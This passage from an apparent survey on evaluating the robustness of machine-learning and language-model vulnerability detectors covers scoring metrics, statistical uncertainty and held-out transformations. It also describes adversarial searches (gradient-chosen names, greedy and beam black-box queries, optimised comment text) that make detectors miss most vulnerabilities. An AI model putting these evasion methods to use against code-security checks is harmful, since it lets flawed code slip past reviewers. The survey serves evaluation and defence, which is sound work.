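| **Mean** | **0.657** | **0.434** | **0.598** | **0.559** |

No model trained on Devign classified more than 53% of the paired functions correctly. Training on the pairs raised accuracy only to about 60%, and those models did little better on Devign than a classifier that labels every function "safe".

To read the second column of scores, it helps to sort the pairs by outcome, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do. A classifier can get both functions right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the patch. If it gives both functions the same label, exactly one of the two answers is right, whichever label it chose. A classifier that does this for every pair scores exactly 0.5. Writing $C$ for the share of pairs with both answers right and $R$ for the share with both wrong,

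$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(C - R).$$

A score clearly below 0.5 therefore means that reversed pairs outnumber correct ones, not that the model is unable to tell the functions apart. CodeBERT scored 0.294, so its reversed pairs outnumber its correct ones by 41 percentage points. The published precision and recall imply that CodeBERT flagged nearly all the patched functions but only 59% of the vulnerable ones. GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder show the same pattern less strongly, while CoTexT flagged almost everything.

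A fix may make a function look more vulnerable because fixes often add code, and longer or more complicated functions may resemble the vulnerable ones in Devign. Alternatively, the two halves of the dataset may differ in some accidental way, since they were extracted separately. But in either case, a model trained on the pairs should have learned to use the difference. CodeBERT trained on them reached only 0.571, whereas inverting all the original CodeBERT's answers would give 0.706. The safer finding is that none of the six models did appreciably better than 0.5. It is harder to interpret how far below 0.5 some of them fell.

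Wrong labels also limit what the test can show. If a function was never vulnerable, a perfect detector would label it safe both before and after the "fix" and get only half the credit for that pair. If only 68% of the functions were truly vulnerable, as in Risse and Böhme's own audit, a perfect detector would score 0.84 rather than 1, which is still nearly twice the mean of 0.434.

Cichoń and Dmitruk repeated the patch test on seven newer language models, prompting them with one function at a time. On 200 pairs from VulnPatchPairs, the models got both functions right in between 8% and 15% of pairs. They mostly gave both functions the same answer and rarely got both wrong, so they were not worse than random guessing, even though guessing separately on each function would get 25% of pairs fully right. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got both functions right in 17.7% of pairs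 and both wrong in 1.9%, for an accuracy of about 58%. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, 0.672, although it flagged both functions in 82% of those pairs. Flagging every function would have given an F1 of 0.667.

Both models have since been superseded, and unlike the bug-finding agents described earlier, neither could run the code or look beyond the function. However, the function alone contained at least part of the information needed to tell vulnerable code from its patch. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on several open models. On pairs of matched length, it ranked the vulnerable function above its patch 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a method based on word frequencies.

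### Do better clean scores come with more robustness?

Clean accuracy may not be even a rough guide to robustness. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a review of security in AI systems for code, that better classifiers don't tend to be more robust, calling robustness "orthogonal to clean performance". They compared six prompted language models with UniXcoder, which they had fine-tuned on Big-Vul, a large collection of C and C++ functions. The rewrites included misleading function names and security checks that protect nothing.

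Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean F1 of the six language models but was the least robust, losing 19.1% of its accuracy on average. GPT-4o lost only 4.4%, partly because its clean accuracy was already low in some cases. But UniXcoder, which had the best clean F1 overall (about 0.85, against 0.61 to 0.66 for the others), was the second most robust, losing 6.1%. These results show that a good clean score doesn't guarantee robustness. They can't show that the two are unrelated, because with only seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

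Across the nine models in *ConceptCoder*, the rank correlation between clean F1 on the four weakness types and F1 after the misleading rewrites is about 0.47, which suggests at most a weak positive relationship and could be due to chance. Magicoder had the lowest clean score of the nine but the third-highest score after the rewrites. Rahman and colleagues also propose training models to recognise steps such as a null check or a memory release. This raised both scores for all nine models, so the two can improve together, though a large gap remains. The clean average rose from 66.3 to 72.2, and the average after rewrites rose from 18.3 to 26.3.

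The type of input a model uses may matter more to its robustness than its score on unmodified code. A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington tested ten vulnerability detectors from four architectural families on three datasets. Renaming variables hurt the detectors that used tokens but had little effect on those that used only the structure of the code. Inserting dead code improved performance on Devign and reduced it on Big-Vul, so the direction of an effect can depend on the dataset. Class balance may be one reason. If extra code makes a detector flag more functions, its performance could rise on Devign, where almost half the functions are vulnerable, and fall on Big-Vul, where very few are.

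The same training can also raise a model's accuracy on unmodified code and reduce its robustness. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture and origin. Both models classified scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, as malicious or benign. On 74 matched pairs of unmodified scripts, the security model was right every time and the general model 95.3% of the time. On 153 rewritten malicious scripts, the security model missed 19 and the general model missed none.

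The 19 misses do not measure how often evasion works in practice. They all came from six kinds of rewrite, applied to 26 scripts in total, and the security model caught the other 127. The clean test also used a different prompt, and changing the prompt fixed some misses and created others. The security model's advantage on clean code came from raising fewer false alarms on benign scripts, and a model that raises fewer alarms will tend to miss more malicious scripts. Some of the apparent loss of robustness could therefore be a shift in the balance between false alarms and misses. Testing rewritten benign scripts would help to reveal this, but every rewritten script was malicious. Even so, the perfect clean score gave no indication of the misses.

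### Where clean accuracy is enough

Suppose a company wants to sort an archive of old code once, to decide which functions its engineers should review first. Nobody will rewrite the archive to fool the classifier, so the company can measure accuracy on a random sample labeled by experts. With 2,700 functions and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. Shortcuts do no harm in this setting. If the company's programmers always call their unsafe buffers `buf`, a classifier that has learned this will label them correctly, even though the name isn't what makes them unsafe. A test on renamed variables would measure a risk that the company doesn't face.

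This defence of clean accuracy is sound only if there is no attacker, the code does not change, and the sample has reliable labels, the same class mix as the archive and no copies of training programs. Developers rename things and move code into helpers in the course of ordinary work, and Zhu and colleagues found that such changes can also cause detector errors. For a codebase still under development, a better check is to train on code written before a certain date and test on code written after it. The result will reflect the changes developers made in that period, but not those an attacker might make on purpose.

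## How to score a classifier on rewritten programs

The results of a test on rewritten programs can be recorded in a table with one row per program, one column for the original version, and one column for each transformation. Each cell records whether the classifier labelled that version correctly. A robustness score reduces the table to a single number, and the several ways of computing it can give very different results for the same classifier.

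### Five measures and their denominators

Suppose there are $N$ test programs and $m$ transformations, each of which applies to every program. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the classifier labels version $j$ of program $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with $j = 0$ for the original. Accuracy on version $j$ is $A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{ij}$, so $A_0$ is clean accuracy. The mean accuracy over transformations and the drop from clean accuracy are

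$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_j, \qquad D = A_0 - \bar{A}.$$

Some papers give the relative drop, $D/A_0$, instead. If accuracy starts at 80%, a "5% drop" could mean a fall to 75% or to 76%.

The rate of changed predictions ignores the correct label. If $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the predicted label for version $j$ of program $i$, the rate is

$$C = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ij} \neq \hat{y}_{i0}].$$

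Worst-case accuracy $W$ gives credit for a program only if every cell in its row is correct. The attack success rate $S$ is the share of initially correct programs that at least one rewrite turns into an error:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(c_{i0}, c_{i1}, \dots, c_{im}), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{W}{A_0}.$$

Definitions vary a little between papers. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which varies a program's inputs instead of its code, requires correct answers on all the variants but not on the original. The formula linking $S$ to $W$ does not hold under this definition.

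| Measure | Denominator | What can score too well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean accuracy | All rewritten programs | Always giving the commoner label |
| Drop from clean accuracy | All originals, all rewritten programs | Any constant answer; new errors offset by lucky corrections |
| Rate of changed predictions | All rewritten programs | Any constant answer; errors that stay errors |
| Worst-case accuracy | All original programs | Always giving the commoner label; a weak set of rewrites |
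| Attack success rate | Originals classified correctly | Any constant answer; being right only on a few easy programs |

Constant classifiers occur in practice. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, prompted the language model CodeLlama-13B to classify 25,536 C and C++ functions, of which 646 were vulnerable. It flagged practically all of them as vulnerable, for a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 2.5%. If a model still flags every function after a rewrite, its accuracy doesn't drop, none of its predictions change and its attack success rate is zero. Its worst-case accuracy on this data would be a clearly poor 2.5%, but a model that called every function safe would score 97.5%. Li and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy as their main metric. It is the average of recall and the share of safe functions that the model labels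 safe, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Another weakness of the drop is that new errors and corrections cancel out. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) gives an example from hardware design, where language models wrote formal checks for circuits. After one rewrite of the circuit code, the number of correct results from one model rose from 159 to 188 out of 295, a gain of about 10 percentage points. But 31 of the original 159, nearly a fifth, had become wrong, while 60 wrong results had become right.

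Counting changed predictions avoids the cancellation but counts harmful and harmless changes together. This is especially a problem with many labels, because one wrong answer can replace another. Rabin and colleagues found that a graph network for naming Java methods changed 2% to 9% of its correct predictions, depending on the transformation and dataset, but 31% to 62% of its wrong ones. Its overall rate of change is therefore a poor measure of how often it lost a correct answer.

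The denominators also become more complicated when a rule applies at several places in one program. Rabin and colleagues rewrote one place at a time, so a method with ten variables gave ten renamed versions. Of their 2.8 million rewritten methods, 64% came from renaming variables and 0.5% from replacing `switch` statements. A pooled average over such a collection mostly reflects performance on renaming. Averaging within each transformation first, as $\bar{A}$ does, gives every transformation equal weight, which may not match how often each kind of rewrite occurs.

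### The same average with different worst cases

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 programs correctly. Under three rewrites it labels 780, 760 and 740 correctly, and no rewrite corrects a wrong answer, so 20, 40 and 60 right answers become wrong. Whether these errors fall on the same programs affects the worst-case score but not the average.

| | Failures on different programs | Failures nested |
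| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that some rewrite breaks | 120 | 60 |
| Mean accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Changed predictions (two labels) | 4% | 4% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 68% | 74% |
| Attack success rate | 15% | 7.5% |

"Nested" means that the 20 failures are among the 40, which are among the 60. An attacker who can choose among the three rewrites for each program then causes no more failures than one who always uses the strongest.

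If no rewrite corrects a wrong answer, the published accuracies are enough to bound the worst case:

$$A_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{m}(A_0 - A_j) \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min_j A_j.$$

In the example, the limits on worst-case accuracy are 68% and 74%. The upper limit always holds, but the lower one may not if rewrites can also correct wrong answers. A rewrite that breaks 100 correct answers and fixes 100 wrong ones doesn't change accuracy, but it may still lower worst-case accuracy by 10 points. A paper that reports only average accuracies therefore leaves worst-case accuracy mostly undetermined.

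The right score depends on who chooses the rewrite. Developers don't choose names to fool a classifier, so an average over rewrites, weighted by how common each change is, describes ordinary maintenance. An attacker needs only one rewrite that fools the classifier, so robustness to attack should be scored by the worst result among each program's rewrites.

Comparing two classifiers by attack success rate alone can mislead, because the rate is computed only over the programs each classifier labels correctly before the attack. Suppose one classifier has 90% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate, and another has 60% and 10%. The first has higher worst-case accuracy, 63% against 54%, even though its attack success rate is three times as high.

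### Searching for the worst rewrite

With three fixed rewrites, the evaluator can try them all. But most rules have parameters, such as the new name in a renaming rule or the inserted code in a dead-code rule, and rules can also follow one another. The number of possible rewrites is therefore usually far too large to try them all, so worst-case accuracy depends on a search.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define an attacker who may apply $k$ transformations in sequence. For a program $x$ with correct label $y$, this $k$-step adversary looks for

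$$\max_{q \in Q^k} L(w, q(x), y),$$

where $Q^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ transformations with every choice of parameters, $w$ stands for the model's parameters, and $q(x)$ is the rewritten program. The loss $L$ grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. Solving this exactly is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

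The approximate search first picks a sequence of transformations and applies them, leaving a blank wherever a new name has to go. It then fills the blanks using the gradient, which estimates how much the loss would rise for each word in the vocabulary. Trying each of the 15,000 words in turn would take 15,000 runs of the model, whereas one gradient calculation ranks them all. The ranking is approximate because the gradient describes small changes, and swapping a name is a large one. The search repeats this for other sequences and keeps the program with the highest loss.

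Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested models that predict a method's name from its body, so they report F1 over the parts of the name. One network with ordinary training scored 37.8 on unmodified Java code. Under attack, its F1 depended heavily on the search:

| | Random words in the blanks | Words chosen by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One transformation | 29.5 | 23.3 |
| Five transformations | 18.8 | 11.5 |

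The same model loses 8 points or 26, depending on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for rewrites that make it fail. Even the five-step search was light, sampling ten sequences for each program out of the $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible with eight transformations. Training models against the one-step adversary reduced the losses.

The amount of rewriting also affects results when there is no search. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports that one clone detector lost 2.2 points of F1 under a light set of composed transformations and 27.2 under the full set. Rabin and colleagues found that renaming more of the variables in a method changed more predictions in two of the three models they tested.

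Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker who can only submit programs and read the scores has to search by trial and error, using one query per submission. If a function has five variables and the attacker has 30 candidate names for each, there are $31^5$, or about 29 million, combinations, since each variable can also keep its name. A greedy search tries all 150 single replacements, keeps the best, then tries 120 for the remaining four variables, and so on, for at most 450 queries. It can miss changes that work only together. For example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that unrolling a loop had no effect on one network by itself but made other transformations more damaging.

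Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly rewritten programs after each round. If it keeps three, the search in the example needs up to 1,050 queries. Beam search can still discard a program that would have succeeded two steps later.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, show how much the choice of search can affect a classifier's score. They attacked the same three vulnerability detectors with several methods. ALERT, which only renames identifiers, succeeded on 50% to 76% of correctly classified programs, depending on the detector. Their own method, which also changes the code's structure, succeeded on about 98% to 99%. For CodeBERT, which has a clean accuracy of 63.8%, these results imply a worst-case accuracy of about 32% under ALERT and 0.7% under their method. The gap reflects both a larger set of rewrites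 and a different way of searching it. Duan and colleagues also report the average number of queries per program, because a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attack took.

Random transformations raise the same issue in a milder form. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the worst result over several random draws, because a single draw can be lucky or unlucky. Adding draws can only make the worst result worse or leave it unchanged. If each draw had an independent 2% chance of fooling the classifier, ten draws would fool it on about 18% of programs and fifty on about 64%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of draws.

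Searching also makes faulty rewrites a bigger problem. If 1% of a rule's outputs accidentally repair the flaw, about 1% of the cases in a fixed test are bad. A search that tries 100 outputs per program has about a 63% chance of finding at least one bad case for each program, and it will tend to select it because a good classifier should change its answer there. An evaluator should therefore check the rewrites that changed the classifier's answer, not just a random sample of the rule's outputs.

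### Why a failed search proves nothing

A successful search produces a rewritten program that anyone can run through the classifier, but a failed search shows only that this method found nothing within its budget. The measured worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, and the measured attack success rate is a lower limit on the true rate.

Random sampling can miss transformation sequences that fool a classifier. Suppose that 50 random sequences of five transformations all fail to fool it on some program. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the 32,768 possible sequences, or roughly 1,900, could still succeed, and an attacker needs only one. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues increased the number of sampled sequences from 10 to 50 for one model, its F1 fell from 29.7 to 27.4, with the last ten samples lowering it by only 0.2. They describe the attack as saturating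 quickly, but this leveling off under random sampling doesn't rule out rare sequences that do much more damage.

More access to a model does not always make a search for attacks stronger. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, attacked detectors with text optimised on a different model and with text optimised on the detector itself. For one kind of edit to StarCoder2-15B's input, optimising on the detector raised the success rate from 4% to 70%, so the first test alone would have made the detector look much more robust than it was. For another detector and another kind of edit, optimising on the detector lowered the rate from 43% to 17%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the optimisation got stuck. An evaluator who had run only that second search would have underestimated the weakness, despite full access to the model.

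To rule out every harmful rewrite, an evaluator has to check a finite set completely or prove a bound.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Li and colleagues report that UniXcoder lost an average of only 0.1% of its performance over four rewrites. Sun and colleagues report that for five of six language-model detectors, at most 13% of correctly detected vulnerabilities were still detected under every attack. The two studies tested different models and also differed in almost every aspect of how they counted results.

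| | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | 23,144, of which 3% are vulnerable | 5,000, all vulnerable |
| Which ones count | All of them | Only those flagged before the attack |
| Rewrites | Four changes to conditions and loops, one place at a time | Five edits that rename identifiers or add text and code that never runs |
| Search | None | Yes, for text that makes a model answer "benign" |
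| Final number | Average change in performance | Share that resists all five attacks |

The 0.1% is a net change, and Li and colleagues don't say how many predictions changed. In another of their tests, they replaced all identifiers and strings with generic labels. The models then raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, and because these changes partly offset each other, average balanced accuracy fell by only 1%. UniXcoder's result is also unusual, since negating a condition and swapping its branches lowered the tested models' performance by 15.8% on average.

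Sun and colleagues score a classifier by its complete resistance, which is one minus the share of detected vulnerabilities on which at least one of five attacks succeeds. Single attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on between 19% and 72% of the vulnerabilities it had detected, with an average of 46%, but its complete resistance was only 13%. For StarCoder2-15B, one attack alone succeeded on 86.8%, and the other four raised the total only to 87.7%.

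The search for an effective rewrite matters at least as much. In one comparison, random text in a comment made the detector miss 13.2% of the vulnerabilities it had detected, while optimised text of the same length made it miss 91.5%. Testing only random text would have made the detector look fairly robust.

A detector that flags everything scores well on complete resistance, as it does on attack success rate. GPT-5-mini had by far the highest complete resistance, at 56%, but it also flagged 54% of 500 benign functions before any attack. It flagged 74% of the vulnerable ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. CodeAstra flagged 69% of vulnerable functions and 70% of benign ones, which is no better than guessing. Its complete resistance was only 0.12%, but it had little detection ability to lose.

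So the results don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues' figure is evidence that UniXcoder's average performance holds up under a few structural edits that were not chosen to fool it. Sun and colleagues show that an attacker with several options can evade most of the six detectors they tested. UniXcoder was not one of the six, and its 0.1% gives no reason to expect it to resist an attacker who searches for edits that fool it.

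### Thresholds

All the measures so far depend on the threshold that turns a probability into a label. In the earlier example, renaming lowered the score of `first_byte` from 0.62 to 0.44, which flips the label at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.4. Even on unmodified code, optimising the threshold improved F1 by up to 54% in *VulnBench* (Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra, 2026).

Rewriting programs may shift all their scores by a similar amount. The classifier then still ranks vulnerable programs above safe ones as well as before, and a new threshold would restore its accuracy. If rewriting scrambles the ranking instead, no threshold can restore it. The area under the ROC curve distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so it does not depend on the threshold.

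A user of the classifier doesn't know which programs have been rewritten, so can't give them a separate threshold. A realistic test therefore sets the threshold on unmodified validation programs and keeps it for all versions of the test programs. Choosing the best threshold for each transformation would make the classifier look more robust than it is in use. The validation set also has to be large enough to give a stable threshold. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, set thresholds for their vulnerability detector using 20 programs per dataset, and got values from 0.19 to 0.59. Each program counts for 5 percentage points of accuracy in a set of 20, so some of that variation may be noise.

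Even with a fixed threshold, precision and recall can move in opposite directions. Lekssays and colleagues moved code into a separate function in 80 programs from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable:

| | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs flagged | 18 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 27 |
| Precision | 100% | 67.5% |
| Recall | 45% | 67.5% |
| F1 | 62% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 67.5% |

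Counts derived from the published scores show that the rewrite made the detector flag more than twice as many programs, adding nine correct alarms and 13 false ones. F1 rose while accuracy fell, so there is a score to support saying either that the rewrite helped or that it hurt. It is clearer to say that the detector became much readier to raise an alarm.

A lower threshold also makes a detector look harder to evade, because an attacker has to push each score down further. Evaluations should therefore report the attack success rate on vulnerable programs together with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

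### How uncertain the scores are

With $N$ independent test programs, an accuracy of $A$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$. For 2,700 programs and an accuracy of 65%, this is about 0.9 percentage points. If a second model scored 62.5% on another 2,700 programs, the difference of 2.5 points would have a standard error of 1.3 points and would be barely distinguishable from chance.

A test on rewrites can do better because it compares each program with itself. Only the programs whose result changes affect the difference. If a rewrite breaks $b$ correct answers and corrects $g$ wrong ones, the drop and its standard error are

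$$D = \frac{b - g}{N}, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + g - \frac{(b-g)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose that rewriting 2,700 programs turns 100 of a classifier's correct answers wrong and 32 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by 2.5 points with a standard error of 0.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. If 400 answers became wrong and 332 became right, the drop would be the same, but its standard error would be 1.0 point. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the accuracy before and after the rewrite.

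In Lekssays and colleagues' example, at least 13 answers became wrong and nine became right. Coin tosses often split this unevenly, so the fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Duan and colleagues use a paired permutation test to compare attack methods, and the same test works for comparing originals with rewrites. The evaluator randomly swaps the two results within each program, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Duan and colleagues also apply Holm's correction, because testing many differences will produce some "significant" ones by luck. With eleven transformations, the smallest p-value has to be below $0.05/11$, or about 0.0045, the next below $0.05/10$, and so on.

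Results on variants of the same program are not independent, because a model that fails on one variant will often fail on the others. Li and colleagues, for example, made 48,182 variants from their 23,144 functions. Suppose a test set has 2,700 programs with ten variants each, and the correlation between results within a program is 0.8. The 27,000 results then carry about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, when the true value is about 0.8.

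The usual remedy is to resample whole programs with a clustered bootstrap, as in the study of hardware checks. The evaluator draws programs at random with replacement, keeps each one together with all its variants, recalculates the score, and repeats. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how uncertain the score is. If the conclusion concerns new projects, the evaluator should resample whole projects, since functions from one project share names and coding habits.

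None of this accounts for randomness in the search. Sun and colleagues repeated one attack on CodeAstra with three random seeds and got a mean success rate of 80.7% with a spread of 9.1 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 58% to 100%, because three runs are too few to estimate the variability well. Most of the study's other results come from a single run.

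Training is also random. Two runs on the same data start from different parameters and read the programs in a different order, so they can end with similar clean accuracy but different weaknesses. This doesn't matter to a company that only wants to evaluate the one model it will deploy. But to show that one training method gives more robust classifiers than another, an evaluator should run each method several times and compare the variation between methods with the variation between runs. Testing one trained model on more programs doesn't measure the variation between runs.

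## What makes a transformation known or unknown

Adding renamed programs to a classifier's training data can improve its results on other renamed programs, but the classifier may have learned to cope only with renaming. Checking whether it is robust to other transformations requires testing it on ones left out of training.

### The split and the gap

Let $T$ be the set of transformations in an evaluation and $A$ the ones the researcher applied to training programs. Let $S(A, t)$ be the score, such as accuracy or F1, of a model trained with $A$ on test programs rewritten by $t$. The transformations in $A$ are known. The others are unknown, provided they also played no part in tuning the model. The known score, the unknown score and the known-unknown gap are

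$$K(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} S(A,t), \qquad U(A) = \frac{1}{|T \setminus A|}\sum_{t \in T \setminus A} S(A,t), \qquad G(A) = K(A) - U(A).$$

The test programs themselves are new to the model in both cases. Only the kind of rewrite differs.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) used such a split in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. They took eight transformations from Tigress, a tool that rewrites C programs, and trained on three of them. Their method, ZigZag, trains two classifiers on shared features. It alternates between pushing the two to disagree about difficult rewritten programs and adjusting the features until the classifiers agree. With ZigZag, one detector, which labels small groups of related statements, had an average F1 of 82.5 on the three known transformations and 79.5 on the five unknown ones.

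A gap like this can exist without any training on rewrites, because the known transformations may simply be easier. To check, we can compute the same difference for a model trained on unmodified code only, using $S(\varnothing, t)$. The published scores of the four detectors give these gaps in F1:

| Detector | Trained on unmodified code | Trained with ZigZag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of statements, recurrent network | 1.1 | 3.0 |
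| Whole functions, convolutional network | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Whole functions, recurrent network | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Whole functions, syntax trees | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Before training, three of the four detectors did about three points better on the "known" transformations than on the unknown ones. Training narrowed this gap, so they gained at least as much on the unknown transformations as on the known ones.

The eight transformations may not be very different from one another, which would make that result less encouraging. In an example from Li, Tang and colleagues, splitting a function in two also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, arrays into pointers and named constants into numbers. If Tigress makes changes like these whichever transformation the user picks, training on three of them already covers much of what the other five do. Training on all eight instead of a subset raised F1 by only 0.7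 points on average, which fits this explanation.

A model that does badly on everything can also have a small gap. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero. The gap therefore needs to be read alongside the two scores it comes from.

### Leave-one-out testing

The result of a single split depends on which transformations end up on which side. Leave-one-out testing removes one transformation at a time from the training data and tests the model on it. With $N$ transformations this takes $N$ trained models. One further model, trained on all of them, gives a cleaner gap:

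$$G_{\text{LOO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in T}\big[\,S(T, t) - S(T \setminus \{t\}, t)\,\big].$$

Leave-one-out compares each transformation with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Eleven transformations require twelve training runs, or 36 with three random seeds. The test is fairly lenient, since the model has trained on every other transformation in the set. Risse and Böhme instead train on each transformation in turn and test on each of the others.

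Leave-one-out testing breaks down when the set contains near-duplicates. Suppose one rule inserts a stock comment:

```c
    /* TODO: tidy this up */
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

and another pastes unrelated code into a comment:

```c
    /* for (i = 0; i < len; i++) sum += a[i]; */
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

If the training data includes programs with a stock comment added, holding out programs with code pasted into a comment tests very little, because a model that has learned to ignore everything between `/*` and `*/` handles both. Suppose the classifier is right on 66% of programs with stock comments, 65% with pasted code and 55% when a loop replaces the call to `memcpy`. An evaluator would then report a gap of 1 point after holding out only the pasted code, but 11 points after holding out only the loop.

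The usual fix is to hold out a whole transformation family at a time. For example, if the test includes a comment rule, training includes none. Someone still has to decide where one family ends and the next begins. An unused string, for instance, shares features with both comments and dead code.

### Degrees of novelty

It is more informative to say how a test transformation differs from the training ones than to call it "unknown". Suppose the training data contained copies of `first_byte` in which `buf` had become `v1` or `v2`, and separate copies with the dead branch `if (sizeof buf < 16) return -1;`. A test could then differ in any of these ways:

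| What is new | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Names, under the same renaming rule | `char header[16] = {0};` |
| The implementation of the rule | `int f1(const char *p1, size_t p2)`, from a renamer that also changes functions and parameters |
| The combination of known rules | `char v1[16] = {0}; if (sizeof v1 < 16) return -1;` |
| The family | `for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = src[i];` in place of `memcpy` |
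| The tool | `tmp = (int )v1[0]; return (tmp);` from a renamer that also reprints the code in its own style |
| The attacker's knowledge | `char checked[16] = {0};`, kept because it fooled the finished model best out of 500 names |

The list is only roughly in order of difficulty, because a new family of transformations from a familiar tool can be easier for a classifier to handle than new names chosen by a determined attacker.

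Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained some models on rewrites with random words in the blanks and others on rewrites with gradient-chosen words, then tested both on gradient-chosen words. For code2seq, a network that takes paths through the syntax tree as input, training on random words improved F1 by about half as much as training on chosen words, on all four datasets. For a network that takes tokens as input, it gave 48% to 84% of the improvement. So a model trained on a rule can still be only partly robust to the words an attacker puts into it.

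A transformation can be unknown even when the words it introduces appear in the training data. The misleading names in the *ConceptCoder* test came from training programs with the opposite label, so a model may have been trained on a name but not in programs with the same label as the test program.

Results from the same models provide some evidence that robustness to single rewrites extends to sequences of them. On one Java dataset, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained the token network against one rewrite at a time. Its F1 was 37.8 on unmodified code, 32.8 under the strongest single rewrite the search found, and 29.7 under sequences of five. With ordinary training, the scores were 32.3, 17.2 and 9.8. The sequences used the same eight rules as the training, so these results don't show whether the robustness extends to new rules.

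Even a transformation that is known in every other respect can cause many misclassifications if an attacker chooses it with access to the trained model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, using classifiers that decide which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. Their method, MHM, proposes a random new name for a random identifier. It always accepts the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer, and sometimes accepts it otherwise. In one program, MHM renamed a variable from `sushu` ("prime number" in Chinese) to `maxindex`, and the classifier gave a wrong answer.

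Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 successful rewrites to the training data, trained new models and attacked those with the same method:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM (takes tokens) | 71.3% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| ASTNN (takes syntax trees) | 92.1% | 54.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |

About half the attacks still worked on the new models, even though those models had trained on examples produced by this method. The attack searched for names that fooled the new models, whereas the training examples had been chosen to fool the old ones. If the evaluator had reused the old rewritten programs, the new models might have looked much more robust. Evaluators who call a transformation "known" should therefore also report whether they tested with fixed rewrites or a fresh search.

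### Unforeseen attacks on image models

Testing on attacks left out of training was familiar in image recognition before it became common for code. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential version, ImageNet-UA. At the time, most researchers trained image classifiers against small changes to pixel values and tested them on the same kind of change. The most common limit on these changes, written $L_\infty$, caps how much any single pixel value may change. Another, $L_2$, caps the overall size of the change.

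Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the designer of the defence doesn't know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. Their test set has six: artificial fog, artificial snow, patterned noise called Gabor noise, distortions of the compressed JPEG data, elastic warping, and $L_1$ changes, where the total size of the pixel changes is capped. The attacks are optimised against the model, so the fog, for example, is placed where it causes the most errors.

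Some attacks are harder than others, so they divide a model's accuracy by what a model trained on that very attack can achieve. For attack $a$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(a) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k} \text{Acc}(a, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k} \text{ATA}(a, \varepsilon_k)},$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the model under test and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy they obtained by training against $a$. The final score is the mean over the six attacks.

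| Training | Score on the $L_\infty$ attack | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
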